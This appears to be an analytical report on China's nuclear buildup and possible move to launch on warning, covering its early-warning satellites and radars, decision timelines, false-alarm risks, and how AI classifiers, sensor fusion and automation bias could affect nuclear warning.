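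Others give more weight to status. Researchers at the Center for Global Security Research, part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, see the arsenal as part of Xi's effort to achieve a "dominant position" in the world. David Logan and Phillip Saunders think China mainly wants a force that can survive an attack, but might seek as many weapons as the United States has if its leaders decided that a great power needs them. In its September 2025 parade, China showed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time. The display fits a wish for status, but it would also make sense as a way to deter an attack.

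In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) argues, according to Cheng's summary, that Xi has surrounded himself with a closed circle chosen for loyalty and that nuclear policy is debated less than before. Few people are in a position to ask how many weapons are enough. This would explain why the force grew so quickly without any public change of doctrine, but the secrecy Zhao describes also makes his explanation hard to test.

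A possible war over Taiwan is another motive for China's nuclear buildup. Gerald Brown argues that a stronger nuclear force could deter the United States from intervening and give China more freedom to fight a conventional war. Logan and Saunders add that China may want to deter limited American nuclear use in such a war. Cheng thinks China is probably considering more tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges or smaller yields and would suit this purpose better than intercontinental missiles in silos. She doubts that China is aiming for parity with the United States.

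These motives can exist together, and most of the new weapons serve several of them, but what might slow the build-up depends on which motive is strongest. If China mainly fears for the survival of its missiles, American limits on tracking or missile defence could help, although China would have difficulty verifying limits on software. Such limits would do much less if China mainly wants status or freedom to act over Taiwan. Zhao reports that Chinese officials want the two countries to stabilise their political relationship before they take up nuclear issues.

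## China's move towards launching on warning

Launch on warning, which China calls an early warning counterstrike, is a way to save silo missiles, which cannot be hidden. China long saw no need for it, because the traditional view was that a force able to strike back after an attack could do without early warning. *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (Zhao, 2015) reports that outside analysts believed China would retaliate only days, or even a week, after being hit. China has since built most of what it would need to retaliate within half an hour.

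### From days to minutes

From 2004, China's defence white papers promised a more "rapid response" by the nuclear forces. That could have meant only retaliating sooner after the first explosions. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, was more explicit. It said that China could launch once it was certain that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way, without waiting for them to explode.

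In a May 2015 white paper, the Chinese government said for the first time that it would "improve strategic early warning" for its nuclear forces. Zhao saw three possible meanings. China might be preparing to launch on warning, it might want missile defences, which also need early warning, or it might only want better intelligence about an enemy's preparations for war. The satellites and radars China has built since make the third meaning unlikely, but they could serve either launch on warning or missile defence.

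Engineers at the Rocket Force University of Engineering published several papers on the early warning counterstrike between 2016 and 2020, including some on how to score the equipment for it. They described the counterstrike as a way to avoid the passive position of having to absorb a nuclear explosion first. The papers show that the missile force's own university had taken up the idea, but not that the leadership had approved it.

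The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* stresses high alert and fast launches but omits the earlier edition's passage on the early warning counterstrike. Cheng infers that China wants the readiness without committing itself to firing before impact. A simpler explanation may be that a different institution wrote the 2020 edition. Cheng attributes both editions to the Academy of Military Sciences, but the Jamestown Foundation lists the National Defense University's press as the publisher of the 2020 edition.

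Stronger evidence came in 2021, when researchers studying satellite images found three new silo fields in the desert, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Solid-fuel missiles suit a fast launch because crews do not have to fuel them first.

The PLA has also practised parts of such a launch:

- In November 2021 an exercise controller told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. The Chinese account did not specify whether the unit was nuclear or conventional.
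- In September 2024 the Rocket Force fired an unarmed intercontinental missile about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at CNA, suggested that it may have been simulating an early warning counterstrike. The Pentagon thinks it was probably practising a show of force for wartime.
- In December 2024 the PLA launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre into western China.

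The December launches are the best evidence of the three, because an early warning counterstrike requires firing several silo missiles quickly. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the U.S. Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, reports the launches. It concludes that China probably made progress towards the capability in 2024 and will keep refining it for the rest of the decade. The report was published in December 2025 and was still the latest edition in November 2026, according to El Cronista.

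The Chinese government has never acknowledged a launch-on-warning posture, though its white paper of November 2025 repeated the aim of improving early warning. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, find that China has what a basic version needs: warning systems, missiles that can launch at short notice, and a command system fast enough to connect them. They do not think the PLA has made the change yet. Kristensen and colleagues also caution that many more silos need not mean a new strategy, because for decades China has had silo missiles that it would arm in a crisis and try to launch before an enemy destroyed them. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, traces the force's size and shape since the 1960s to Chinese leaders' views of the main adversary, so a faster response would not require new aims either.

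### Satellites and radars

China's warning satellites carry infrared sensors that can detect a rocket's hot exhaust. Like the radar satellite that followed the Japanese tanker, they stay above the same part of the Earth. China describes them as communications test satellites. They are also known as Huoyan-1, or "Fire Eye", probably after the Monkey King of Chinese legend, whose fiery eyes can tell good from evil.

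Cheng counts three of these satellites, while Kristensen and colleagues put the likely total at five. The figures are compatible because Cheng relies on a 2023 article, and the Pentagon reports two more launches in 2024 and early 2025.

An infrared satellite can easily track a missile only while its engines burn, usually for a few minutes. Large ground-based radars then have to find it again. These radars steer their beams electronically and can detect a missile thousands of kilometres away. Analysts have located them at Korla in the far west, near Pingliang in Gansu, in Huanan County in the north-east, and in the coastal provinces of Zhejiang and Shandong. The Strategic Support Force operated the radars until China dissolved the force in 2024. Cheng thinks its dissolution probably gave the Central Military Commission closer control over early warning.

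These sensors would be much less useful for detecting bombers and cruise missiles, which give off far less heat than a large rocket. PLA researchers work on detecting both, but the Jamestown Foundation finds that they connect this work to air and missile defence. Launching on warning therefore cannot save the missiles in the silos from an attack the sensors miss, such as one by stealth bombers.

### The order and the warheads

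The Central Military Commission would send the launch order down the six-step alert sequence. At the fourth step, designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only on a formal order from the commission. At the fifth, silo crews begin pre-launch work. To launch on warning, China would have to complete all six steps in less than half an hour or complete most of them beforehand.

Warhead storage is a bigger obstacle. China keeps most of its warheads in regional stores and in a central one under the Qinling mountains. Each of the Rocket Force's regional bases has a special unit that looks after warheads, and support regiments may deliver them to the missile brigades by rail and road. Brigade personnel probably fit the warheads at the silo fields, and underground facilities there may be used to store them. Even so, a crew could hardly fetch a warhead, mount it and launch within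 half an hour, so China can launch on warning only those missiles that already carry warheads.

This is why it matters whether the missiles in the new silos carry warheads in peacetime. The Pentagon believes that the missiles in more than 100 of the silos are meant to support an early warning counterstrike, but without warheads they would be no use in responding to a surprise attack.

### How long leaders would have

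Zhao estimates that an intercontinental missile would take 20 to 30 minutes to reach China from the United States. The Pentagon reports that China's satellites can detect one within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon gives no source for these figures and qualifies them with "reportedly".

The length of the remaining steps is not public. Suppose that officers need three minutes to assess the alert and reach the leaders, and that authenticating the order, sending it and getting the missiles safely out of their silos takes another eight. With a 30-minute flight, the leaders would have 15 minutes to decide, which is the most Zhao estimates they could expect.

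The last column of the table applies the same assumptions to a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away, which would take about 18 minutes to arrive on a normal path.

| Event | Minutes after launch: intercontinental missile | Minutes after launch: submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Leaders learn of the attack | 7 | 7 |
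| Last moment to order a launch | 22 | 10 |
| Warhead lands | 30 | 18 |
| **Time to decide** | **15** | **3** |

The second case is close to Hans Kristensen's warning, quoted by Cheng, that the posture would leave only a couple of minutes for deliberation. A submarine could shorten the time further by firing a missile on a flatter path.

An attack on the leaders would be faster still. A missile fired at Beijing from 2,000 kilometres away would land after about 12 minutes, which in this example is five minutes after the leaders learned of it. The silos in the far desert might survive longer, but there might be nobody left to order a launch.

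Waiting for radar to confirm the satellite's detection would use up most of the decision time. Because the Earth is curved, a radar near the target cannot detect a missile on a 10,000-kilometre flight until it is about 3,600 kilometres away, roughly 11 minutes before impact. That is minute 19 in the table, so the leaders would have only three minutes left to decide. A radar 1,000 kilometres further forward would give them three or four more minutes.

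Coastal radars could detect a submarine-launched missile within a few minutes of launch, so confirmation would take less time, but leaders would have very little time to begin with. A rule that two different kinds of sensor must agree, which the United States uses to guard against false alarms, is therefore hardest to follow in the attacks where leaders would feel the most pressure to act.

### What machines could do

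Computers could carry out every step from detecting an attack to firing the missiles. Outsiders know very little about how far China has automated any of these steps.

| Step | What a computer could do | What is known about China |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Pick out a rocket's exhaust in infrared images | The satellites are in orbit, but their software is secret |
| Tracking | Join up reports from satellites and radars | PLA researchers have published designs |
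| Impact prediction | Calculate the path from position and speed | China has tested missile defences, which need such calculations |
| Options | List which missiles could launch, and at what | The PLA wants decision aids, but no nuclear one is publicly known |
| Transmission | Check the order and pass it to many units at once | The order probably goes straight to launch units |
| Launch | Fire without a human crew | No public evidence, and analysts think it unlikely |

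Some of these steps, such as predicting where a ballistic missile will land, do not need AI. AI is more useful for recognising a missile from incomplete data. Researchers linked to the PLA's missile test complex at Korla have proposed combining several sensors to make recognition faster and more automatic. Their paper is a design study, so it does not show that a warning centre uses such a system.

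The Rocket Force may also value speed in transmission. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the director of an office at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy received praise in November 2025 for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. Removing them may have done little harm if they were duplicate passwords, but it made an accident more likely if they were checks against an unauthorized launch. The foundation nevertheless thinks China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system. A 2021 article in the PLA's official newspaper argued against building one, citing two Cold War false alarms.

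La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, quotes two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences. They write that AI and other technologies could help the United States cut its nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Neither researcher is likely to have seen the American system from inside, but a PLA planner who believed their forecast would have a reason to want the same speed.

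If software saved the officers in the table two minutes, the leaders could use that time to check the alarm rather than launch sooner. The danger is that the PLA might instead plan on the shorter time, for example by requiring an answer within five minutes even when 15 were available.

### Does it break the no-first-use pledge?

Chinese officials and officers disagree about whether launch on warning would violate China's no-first-use pledge. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* says that launching before incoming enemy warheads explode would be consistent with the pledge. The Rocket Force engineers seem to agree, since they define the counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike. But Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, has said that launch on warning would violate the pledge and has called on all nuclear states to abandon the practice.

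Whether launching on warning would count as first use depends on when a country has "used" a nuclear weapon, which is disputed. If use means launching, China would be second when it fired in response to missiles already in flight, even if its own warheads exploded first. If use means an explosion, China could be first. In an April 2026 report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chinese government promised a counterstrike if China "suffers a nuclear attack", which could refer to missiles in flight or only to explosions.

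Even on the first definition, launching on warning would keep the pledge only if the warning was right. If China launched because of a false alarm, it would have used nuclear weapons first, whatever its leaders believed at the time. Zhao points out that warhead ambiguity is a related problem. Even a correct warning might not show whether the incoming missiles were nuclear, or whether they were aimed at China's nuclear weapons or at other forces nearby. Leaders who waited for an explosion would at least know whether the attack was nuclear.

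### Protection against attack, exposure to error

The case for launching on warning is that it makes a disarming attack much less attractive. Suppose that China has 100 armed missiles in silos and an enemy aims two warheads at each. Each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If China waits until after the attack to launch, about four missiles will survive. If the enemy thinks China has even a 50 per cent chance of firing all 100 in time, it must expect an average of 52 in return. An imperfect warning system can therefore still deter such an attack.

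Kristensen and colleagues note that the United States and Russia both keep missiles ready to launch on warning and call this necessary and stabilising. China probably wants similar protection. Cheng adds an American argument that missiles should be kept constantly ready because putting them on alert during a crisis could itself alarm the other side.

The case against launching on warning is that China would lose its best test of an alarm, which is to wait about half an hour and see whether warheads explode. If it launched on warning, it would have to decide before it could find out, and it could not recall its missiles. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, argued in 2024 that higher readiness among the major nuclear powers would make false alarms more likely. He was criticising American policy, but the argument applies equally to China's.

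China could also respond to a warning without launching missiles. Zhao suggests sending mobile launchers out of their garrisons or moving missiles into deep tunnels. If trucks left ten minutes after the alert at 30 kilometres an hour, they could be eight kilometres away when an intercontinental missile landed. If a warhead destroys trucks within three kilometres, as assumed earlier, the attacker would need about seven warheads instead of one to cover the area around the garrison. If the alarm proved false, the trucks could return. Dispersal wouldn't protect the missiles in silos, but leaders might find it easier to wait if they expected mobile missiles to survive. Zhao also suggests limiting launch on warning to serious crises.

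Agreements to announce missile tests would remove one source of alarm. China has such an agreement with Russia covering some launches. It told the United States about its September 2024 test in the Pacific but has not agreed to do so regularly. It suspended talks with Washington on arms control and nonproliferation in April 2024.

### Alert levels, warheads and delegation

Outsiders do not know how many missiles China keeps ready in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues think the "moderate" alert level the government describes could mean that a few units have warheads on their missiles, or that the commission keeps warheads nearby and can release them quickly. The Pentagon has reported "high alert duty" drills in which a missile battalion stands ready to launch rapidly, but crews can practise this without real warheads. US defence intelligence judged in 2024 that China was bringing its newer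 silos into the early warning counterstrike posture, though it is unclear how many will be on high alert.

SIPRI estimates that China has up to 34 warheads on operational missiles, which suggests that any force able to launch on warning today is small. Some of those warheads are probably on submarines, which would leave even fewer for the silos. The number could rise quickly in a crisis, which is also when leaders would be most likely to believe an alarm.

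It is also unclear who could give the order if Xi were dead or out of reach. The simplest way to guarantee retaliation would be to let commanders fire on their own authority in some circumstances. Cheng thinks Xi would be reluctant to do this, because he has concentrated power in his own hands and repeatedly purged the Rocket Force's leadership. The purges have also reached the Central Military Commission, where by the spring of 2025 one vice-chairman had reportedly been detained and another member suspended. Tight control makes an unauthorized launch less likely, but it leaves retaliation dependent on a few people whom a submarine-launched missile could kill within minutes.

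Submarines make this choice harder. On land, China prevents unauthorized launches by keeping warheads and missiles apart. Chinese experts cited in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* point out that this is difficult to do at sea. A submarine must leave port with warheads aboard to be able to retaliate, but this takes both the warheads and the missiles out of the commission's physical control.

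## AI in missile warning and the risk of false alarms

A country that launches on warning has to trust its sensors and software. Chinese engineers have studied why warning satellites raise false alarms and have proposed several remedies, some of which use AI.

### What a satellite can mistake for a missile

A rocket's hot exhaust shines brightly in two narrow infrared bands, at wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres. The atmosphere absorbs most of the light that the ground gives off in these bands, so a satellite watching them sees a fairly dark Earth. A climbing rocket stands out against this background, but some other things do too.

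*A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the causes of false alarms by where they arise. Most of the team worked at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan.

- **Space:** The Moon or a sunlit spacecraft can enter the satellite's view and appear to move like a ballistic missile.
- **Air:** Thin, high clouds of ice crystals can reflect sunlight straight at the satellite, and a sensitive detector may pick up the exhaust of a fighter jet.
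- **Ground:** Forest fires and factories give off heat, while snow, desert and calm sea reflect the Sun.
- **The system itself:** Electronic noise, a broken component or a software error can look like a signal.

Several of the same researchers had examined the first group a year earlier in *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources for infrared early warning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019).

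The 2020 review also gives examples from American satellites. In December 1990, a few hours before Iraq fired a Scud missile, one satellite reported a missile that turned out to be a B-52 bomber in flight. In 2014 the newer American satellites recorded more than 8,000 infrared events, of which only 403 were missiles. Crews could recognise many of the others as harmless, so not all of them were false alarms. Accuracy is still a poor measure of a warning program, because a program that called every one of these events harmless would have been right about 95 per cent of the time and missed every missile.

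### Telling a fire from a rocket

One pixel in a warning satellite's image covers about a square kilometre of ground, far more than most fires. Li, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Radiation Interference Characteristics of Sub-pixel Fire Points on Infrared Early Warning Satellite*, therefore treat such a pixel as a mixture. If a fire fills a share P of the pixel, its brightness is

P × (brightness of the fire) + (1 − P) × (brightness of the ground)

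At 2.7 micrometres, a surface at 1,000 kelvins (about 730°C) glows roughly 250,000 times as strongly as one at 300 kelvins (27°C). Ignoring reflected sunlight, a fire that hot therefore makes a whole pixel about 2,500 times brighter even if it fills only 1 per cent of it.

The researchers compared the exhaust of an American Titan IIIB rocket at an altitude of 18 kilometres with 11,480 fires. A NASA instrument had recorded the fires in August 2018 in the area visible from a satellite above 100° west longitude. The table gives brightness in kilowatts per steradian, a measure of the power emitted in a given direction.

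| | Short-wave band (about 2.7 µm) | Mid-wave band (about 4.3 µm) |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket exhaust | 575 | 186 |
| Median fire | 7 | 44 |
| Fires brighter than the exhaust | 45 (0.4%) | 723 (6.3%) |

If a satellite raised an alarm at anything as bright as this rocket, fires alone would set off about 23 alarms a day in the mid-wave band and one or two in the short-wave band. Software can reduce false alarms further by comparing the two bands. The rocket was three times brighter in the short-wave band, while the median fire was about six times brighter in the mid-wave band, so the software can mark anything brighter in the mid-wave band as a probable fire. This test is less reliable for very hot fires, because their light shifts towards shorter wavelengths. Some of the 45 brightest fires were probably that hot.

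The study covers one large rocket at one height and one viewing angle. A smaller missile would have dimmer exhaust, and more fires would outshine it. The researchers also took the satellite's characteristics from an American model, so China's satellites may do better or worse.

In their 2020 review, Li and colleagues propose using AI to filter out false alarms. Engineers would first build a library of known false targets from maps of hot and reflective places, weather data and predicted satellite orbits. They would then train a classifier, such as a neural network, on each target's time, position, brightness and shape. The classifier would assess every signal that crossed the alarm threshold and notify the operator if it classified the alarm as false. The operator would still make the decision.

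The review describes this design but does not test it. The training data could include thousands of fires but very few missiles launched close to one. If the classifier labelled such a missile a fire, a tool meant to prevent false alarms would miss a real launch.

### Checking several images

Software can also check whether a signal lasts. Suppose random noise crosses the threshold at a given spot in one image out of 1,000, while a real missile crosses it in 90 per cent of images. If the software requires a detection in at least three of five successive images, it still detects the missile 99 per cent of the time, while noise meets the requirement only about once in 100 million sets of five. But this works only if the noise in each image is independent of the noise in the others, and a fire or a reflection that lasts several minutes will appear in all five.

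Because a missile moves between images, the software also has to link detections in different places. The usual method applies the threshold to each image and then joins the surviving points into a track. Another method follows every candidate through several images before deciding which ones are real. According to the 2020 review, this finds fainter targets with fewer false alarms, but it needs so much computing that engineers struggle to run it in real time. *Research Status and Prospect of Single Frame Infrared Dim Small Target Detection* (2024) likewise describes multi-image methods as slow, and single-image methods as widely used for early warning. If a satellite took an image every ten seconds, five images would take 40 seconds, nearly half the time China's satellites reportedly take to detect a missile.

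The Jamestown Foundation cites a 2021 Chinese method that combines several radar scans as an example of a technical safeguard against false alarms. Two of the engineers behind it, Liu Hongliang and Yue Kai, published a related method with other colleagues in *Cognitive target detection method based on tracking information* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The radar uses a target's past motion to predict a small region where it should appear next, then adjusts the threshold inside that region so that it can pick up a weaker echo.

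The adjustment is limited because the designers fix how often a track may pick up a false echo. If the region contains 100 cells and they accept a 1 per cent chance of a false echo somewhere in it, each cell can have a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000. In simulations the method improved both detection and tracking. However, it starts with a target that the radar has already confirmed, so it would help a crew keep track of a missile but would not tell them whether the first alarm was genuine.

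### Fuzzy neural networks

Researchers at the Early Warning Academy have also tried to identify ballistic missile targets by combining many measurements. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target Based on MIMOFNN*, use a fuzzy neural network, in which an object might count as "fast" to a degree of 0.8 and "hot" to a degree of 0.3, for example. The network learns how much each should matter. The method has four steps:

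1. Several sensors each measure several features of the target.
2. The network combines the measurements into a verdict on what the target is.
3. At the next moment it produces a new verdict and merges it with the previous one.
4. It repeats this until the combined verdict passes a threshold, and then decides.

The researchers report that the method worked in experiments and was robust to noise. In 2018, one of them, Li Changxi, and two colleagues published another missile-recognition method based on the same type of network.

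Merging verdicts over time improves a classification only if each look adds new evidence, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a target is equally likely to be a warhead or a decoy, and each look favours "warhead" by three to one. The chance that it is a warhead rises to 75 per cent after one look, 90 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the program decides after the third look. But if a well-made decoy shows the same misleading feature every time, the second and third looks add no information, and the correct figure is still 75 per cent when the program reports 96.

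In a newer study from Nanjing University, *Midcourse Ballistic Target Recognition Based on ResNet18-SVM*, Yang, Wei and Zhang (2024) use a deep neural network to sort radar targets into warheads, heavy decoys, light decoys and debris. They added a second classifier to the network, which raised its recognition rate by an average of 1.9 per cent. All of their radar data came from simulations. Such programs are most useful for missile defence, where an interceptor has to hit the warhead rather than a decoy. They are less useful to a warning centre, which first needs to know whether any missile is coming.

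### Two sensors and two rules

A warning centre needs a rule for combining its sensors' reports, however good each sensor is. Suppose a satellite and a radar each miss 5 per cent of attacks and give one false alarm per 1,000 eight-hour watches, and that their errors are independent. The centre could require both sensors to report an attack before acting, or act on a report from either.

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
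|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 5% | 1 in 1,000 watches | 11 months | 0.1% |
| Both must agree | 9.75% | 1 in 1,000,000 watches | 900 years | 47% |
| Either is enough | 0.25% | About 1 in 500 watches | 5 to 6 months | 0.05% |

The last column assumes that an attack occurs in one watch out of a million. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly doubles the share of attacks missed, compared with a single sensor, but makes false alarms 1,000 times rarer. A government that fears a surprise attack above all might prefer to act on either sensor. It would then face about two false alarms a year, each an enormous risk if it would launch missiles in response.

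The figure of 900 years assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose that both sensors send their reports through one computer, and that a fault in it makes both appear to report an attack once in 100,000 watches. The stricter rule would then produce 11 false alarms per million watches instead of one, which is a false alarm every 83 years. The computer would cause ten of the 11. The chance that an alarm is real would drop from 47 per cent to about 8 per cent.

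Better sensors would barely reduce false alarms. If each gave a tenth as many, the total would still be just over ten per million watches. Giving each sensor its own computer would help much more.

A shared weakness can also cause both sensors to miss an attack. If an enemy had a 1 per cent chance of disabling both by hacking, the share of attacks missed under the looser rule would rise from 0.25 per cent to about 1.25 per cent.

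### The false alarms of 1980 and 1983

On 3 June 1980, a failed computer chip caused a false alarm in which American warning screens showed Soviet missiles on their way, in numbers that kept changing at random. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. A rule requiring warnings from two kinds of sensor would not have been enough if the crews had looked only at their screens, since a faulty computer can display false reports from both. The crews needed to be able to check directly with the sensor stations, as American officers had done during the false alarm of 1979.

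A sensor error caused the Soviet alarm that Stanislav Petrov judged to be false in September 1983. According to the 2020 review, the Sun and an American missile base lay in the same direction from the satellite, and high clouds reflected strong sunlight into its detector. Radar does not respond to sunlight, so it could have exposed the error, but only several minutes later, when real missiles would have come within its range.

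Infrared satellites and radars work well together because different things fool them. AI could weaken this advantage if one program interpreted the data from both, since a program trained on a single set of simulated attacks might make the same mistake with each sensor.

### Do Chinese specialists worry more about missed attacks?

Saalman's 2018 article found that Chinese authors were more concerned with false negatives than American analysts were. In a later interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, she explained the point by describing a long-standing Chinese fear of being caught off guard by a new technology or a precision strike. She added that Chinese military planners also see the danger of a false positive, particularly one caused by false information entering their systems. She thinks this partly explains their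 interest in quantum encryption, which uses the physics of single particles to protect messages.

In her 2019 study for the Nautilus Institute, Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, also found more concern about false negatives. She noted that China seems to have had less experience with false alarms than the United States or Russia, which have operated warning satellites for decades.

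This priority suited the force China had at the time. As long as China planned to retaliate only after warheads had exploded, a false alarm would have done little harm, while a missed attack could have destroyed most of its small arsenal. Launching on warning makes a false alarm far more dangerous, so it would be risky for Chinese engineers to keep setting their thresholds mainly to avoid missing an attack.

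It is uncertain whether Chinese specialists fear missed attacks more than false alarms. Saalman compared Chinese technical writing with the work of American military analysts, and engineers who want to improve a sensor often write about what it fails to detect. The PLA would also have good reason to keep its rules for checking an alarm out of technical journals. Her article also appeared before the Academy's studies of 2019 to 2021. Li and colleagues warn in their review that false alarms waste resources, make crews less alert, and could lead to a mistaken counterattack. A few papers cannot settle the question, but at least some specialists who work on warning satellites take false alarms seriously.

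### Fusion and separate confirmation

In an April 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom discuss dual phenomenology, the rule that two physically different kinds of sensor must each confirm an attack. China has built the satellites and radars needed to follow this rule, but Richter and Tom think it probably has no such safeguard, citing the PLA's emphasis on speed and Chinese research on sensor fusion. Once data from different sensors have been merged, officers may be unable to trace an alarm to a particular sensor. Under time pressure, they may accept a result that looks certain.

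Suppose a fusion program multiplies the odds of an attack that it gets from each sensor and reports an attack when the result is at least 1,000 to one in favour. Sunlight dazzles the satellite, and its reading puts the odds at 100,000 to one in favour. The radar detects nothing, which puts the odds at ten to one against. The combined odds are 10,000 to one in favour, so the program reports an attack despite the radar reading.

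Fusion also has advantages. If two sensors each gave odds of 50 to one that an attack was under way, the program would calculate combined odds of 2,500 to one and report the attack. A rule that required 100 to one from each sensor would miss it. Fusion can also keep a warning system working when one sensor fails.

The Chinese paper *Target Recognition Method of Ballistic Mission Based on Experts Trust* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) addresses a weakness in how Dempster–Shafer theory, a standard method of combining evidence, handles contradictory sensors. Suppose one sensor gives a 99 per cent chance that an object is a missile and a 1 per cent chance that it is a fire. Another gives a 99 per cent chance that it is a spacecraft and also a 1 per cent chance that it is a fire. The standard formula then gives a 100 per cent chance of fire, because that is the only possibility neither sensor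 rules out. The paper's method handles such cases by separating conflicting evidence from the rest. This may identify the object more accurately, but an officer checking an alarm also needs to know that the sensors disagreed.

Fusion does not rule out separate confirmation, as Richter and Tom acknowledge. A warning centre could use fused data to calculate where a missile is heading and still require separate reports from the satellite and radar crews before anyone considered a launch. Engineers can design a system in which each sensor makes its own detections before fusion. In a study of networked radars by Wang, Yi and Kong (2019), each radar detects targets over several scans and then sends its results to a fusion centre. In simulations this improved detection by 4 to 6 decibels over the usual method. A radar-only network would not satisfy dual phenomenology, but a system that included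 satellites could have the same structure.

There is some evidence of fusion in actual equipment. At an air show in 2018, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group displayed a family of warning systems with "multi-source fusion". Kania reports that the missile warning system was meant to support both missile defence and "strategic counterattacks". Little technical information is available about these systems, and it is not known whether they keep each sensor's report separate.

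Richter and Tom write in their article's summary that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously that the question is difficult to judge with high confidence, and that China does not seem to be making such safeguards a strategic priority. The evidence better supports the cautious wording. They looked for three signs of separate confirmation: fused verdicts that are only advisory, separate algorithms for each kind of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms among leaders. They found few of these signs in Chinese journals and debates. But the PLA would probably keep its rules for confirming a nuclear attack secret whether they were strict or lax, so the lack of published signs is only weak evidence that the safeguards don't exist.

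Their point about speed is stronger, because it does not depend on what Chinese authors choose to publish. Waiting for radar confirmation could use up most of the time leaders have to decide, and any country in China's position would be tempted to skip it.

### The Chinese debate about AI in warning

Some Chinese authors, including Zhang Dongdong in the 2022 article that Saalman summarises, expect AI to make false alarms less likely. Richter and Tom cite Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun (2022) for the view that AI can improve the quality of sensor data, separate real alarms from false ones, and give leaders more time. The Jamestown Foundation, in its 2025 review of the debate, attributes much the same argument to a 2021 article in China's Journal of Intelligence. The Foundation cites Zhang Huang and Du on the threat that drone swarms pose to nuclear forces, so they may be less optimistic than Richter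 and Tom imply.

Other Chinese authors doubt that AI would be reliable enough. One points out that good training data are scarce in the nuclear field. Engineers can collect data on test launches and simulate large attacks, but no warning system has ever recorded a real nuclear missile attack.

An enemy could also mislead the program. On 20 July 2021 the PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, published a warning that someone who understood how a model weighs information could reveal or hide things to make it draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers have raised the possibility of deepfakes, such as a false recording of a national leader that reaches another country's intelligence service.

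Cyberattacks are most dangerous when leaders have little time to decide. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies argued that adding AI to nuclear command systems would increase the risk of escalation. The 2025 review connects this risk with new vulnerabilities in those systems. In 2021 analysts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described one route to escalation, in which an AI-assisted cyberattack could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that their owner would struggle to detect it or work out who was responsible. A country that launches on warning might have to act before it found out. AI can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, so its overall effect on security depends on whether attackers or defenders use it better.

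In 2021 the PLA Daily argued against automatic retaliation by citing two Cold War false alarms, those of 1980 and 1983. Both support its argument, because people stopped a machine's error each time. They are weaker evidence on whether AI should help with warning. Neither alarm involved machine learning, and a program with data on the positions of the Sun, the clouds and the satellite might have identified the reflected sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm. It could not have prevented the 1980 alarm if the chip had failed after the program had run.

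### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and to stop looking for its errors. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects the danger to change over time. People may overestimate how well a technology works when it is new and fashionable, then trust it less than it deserves once it has improved. The aim is for users to judge its reliability accurately.

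A more accurate program can leave a warning centre no safer if its officers become less careful. Suppose a program gives a false alarm once in 1,000 watches and officers catch nine out of ten. One false alarm gets past them in every 10,000 watches. Engineers then improve the program so that it gives only one false alarm in 10,000 watches. If the officers now trust it so much that they catch none, one still gets past them in every 10,000 watches.

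Petrov resisted this tendency, partly because he knew that the Soviet satellite system had flaws. An officer who has watched a program give correct answers for ten years would find it harder to overrule, especially if the program cannot show how it reached its answer. But crews who have learned to ignore a system after too many false alarms may also ignore a real warning.

The bias can begin outside the warning centre. Shanahan warns that AI in the many systems that inform nuclear commanders could give leaders false confidence in what they are told. If one program forecasts a war and another reports a missile, the report will seem to confirm the forecast, even if both rely on the same mistaken intelligence.

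Warning crews can reduce automation bias by making their own judgement before they see the program's. The software can also display each sensor's report separately and clearly flag any conflicts between them. Both measures take time, so a country that plans to launch within minutes has a reason to leave them out.

### Why automatic retaliation is unlikely

A fully automatic system would launch missiles without any human decision. The best-known step toward one was Perimeter, a Cold War Soviet system. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, it would have contacted the general staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders and fired rockets that transmitted the order. Specialists still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

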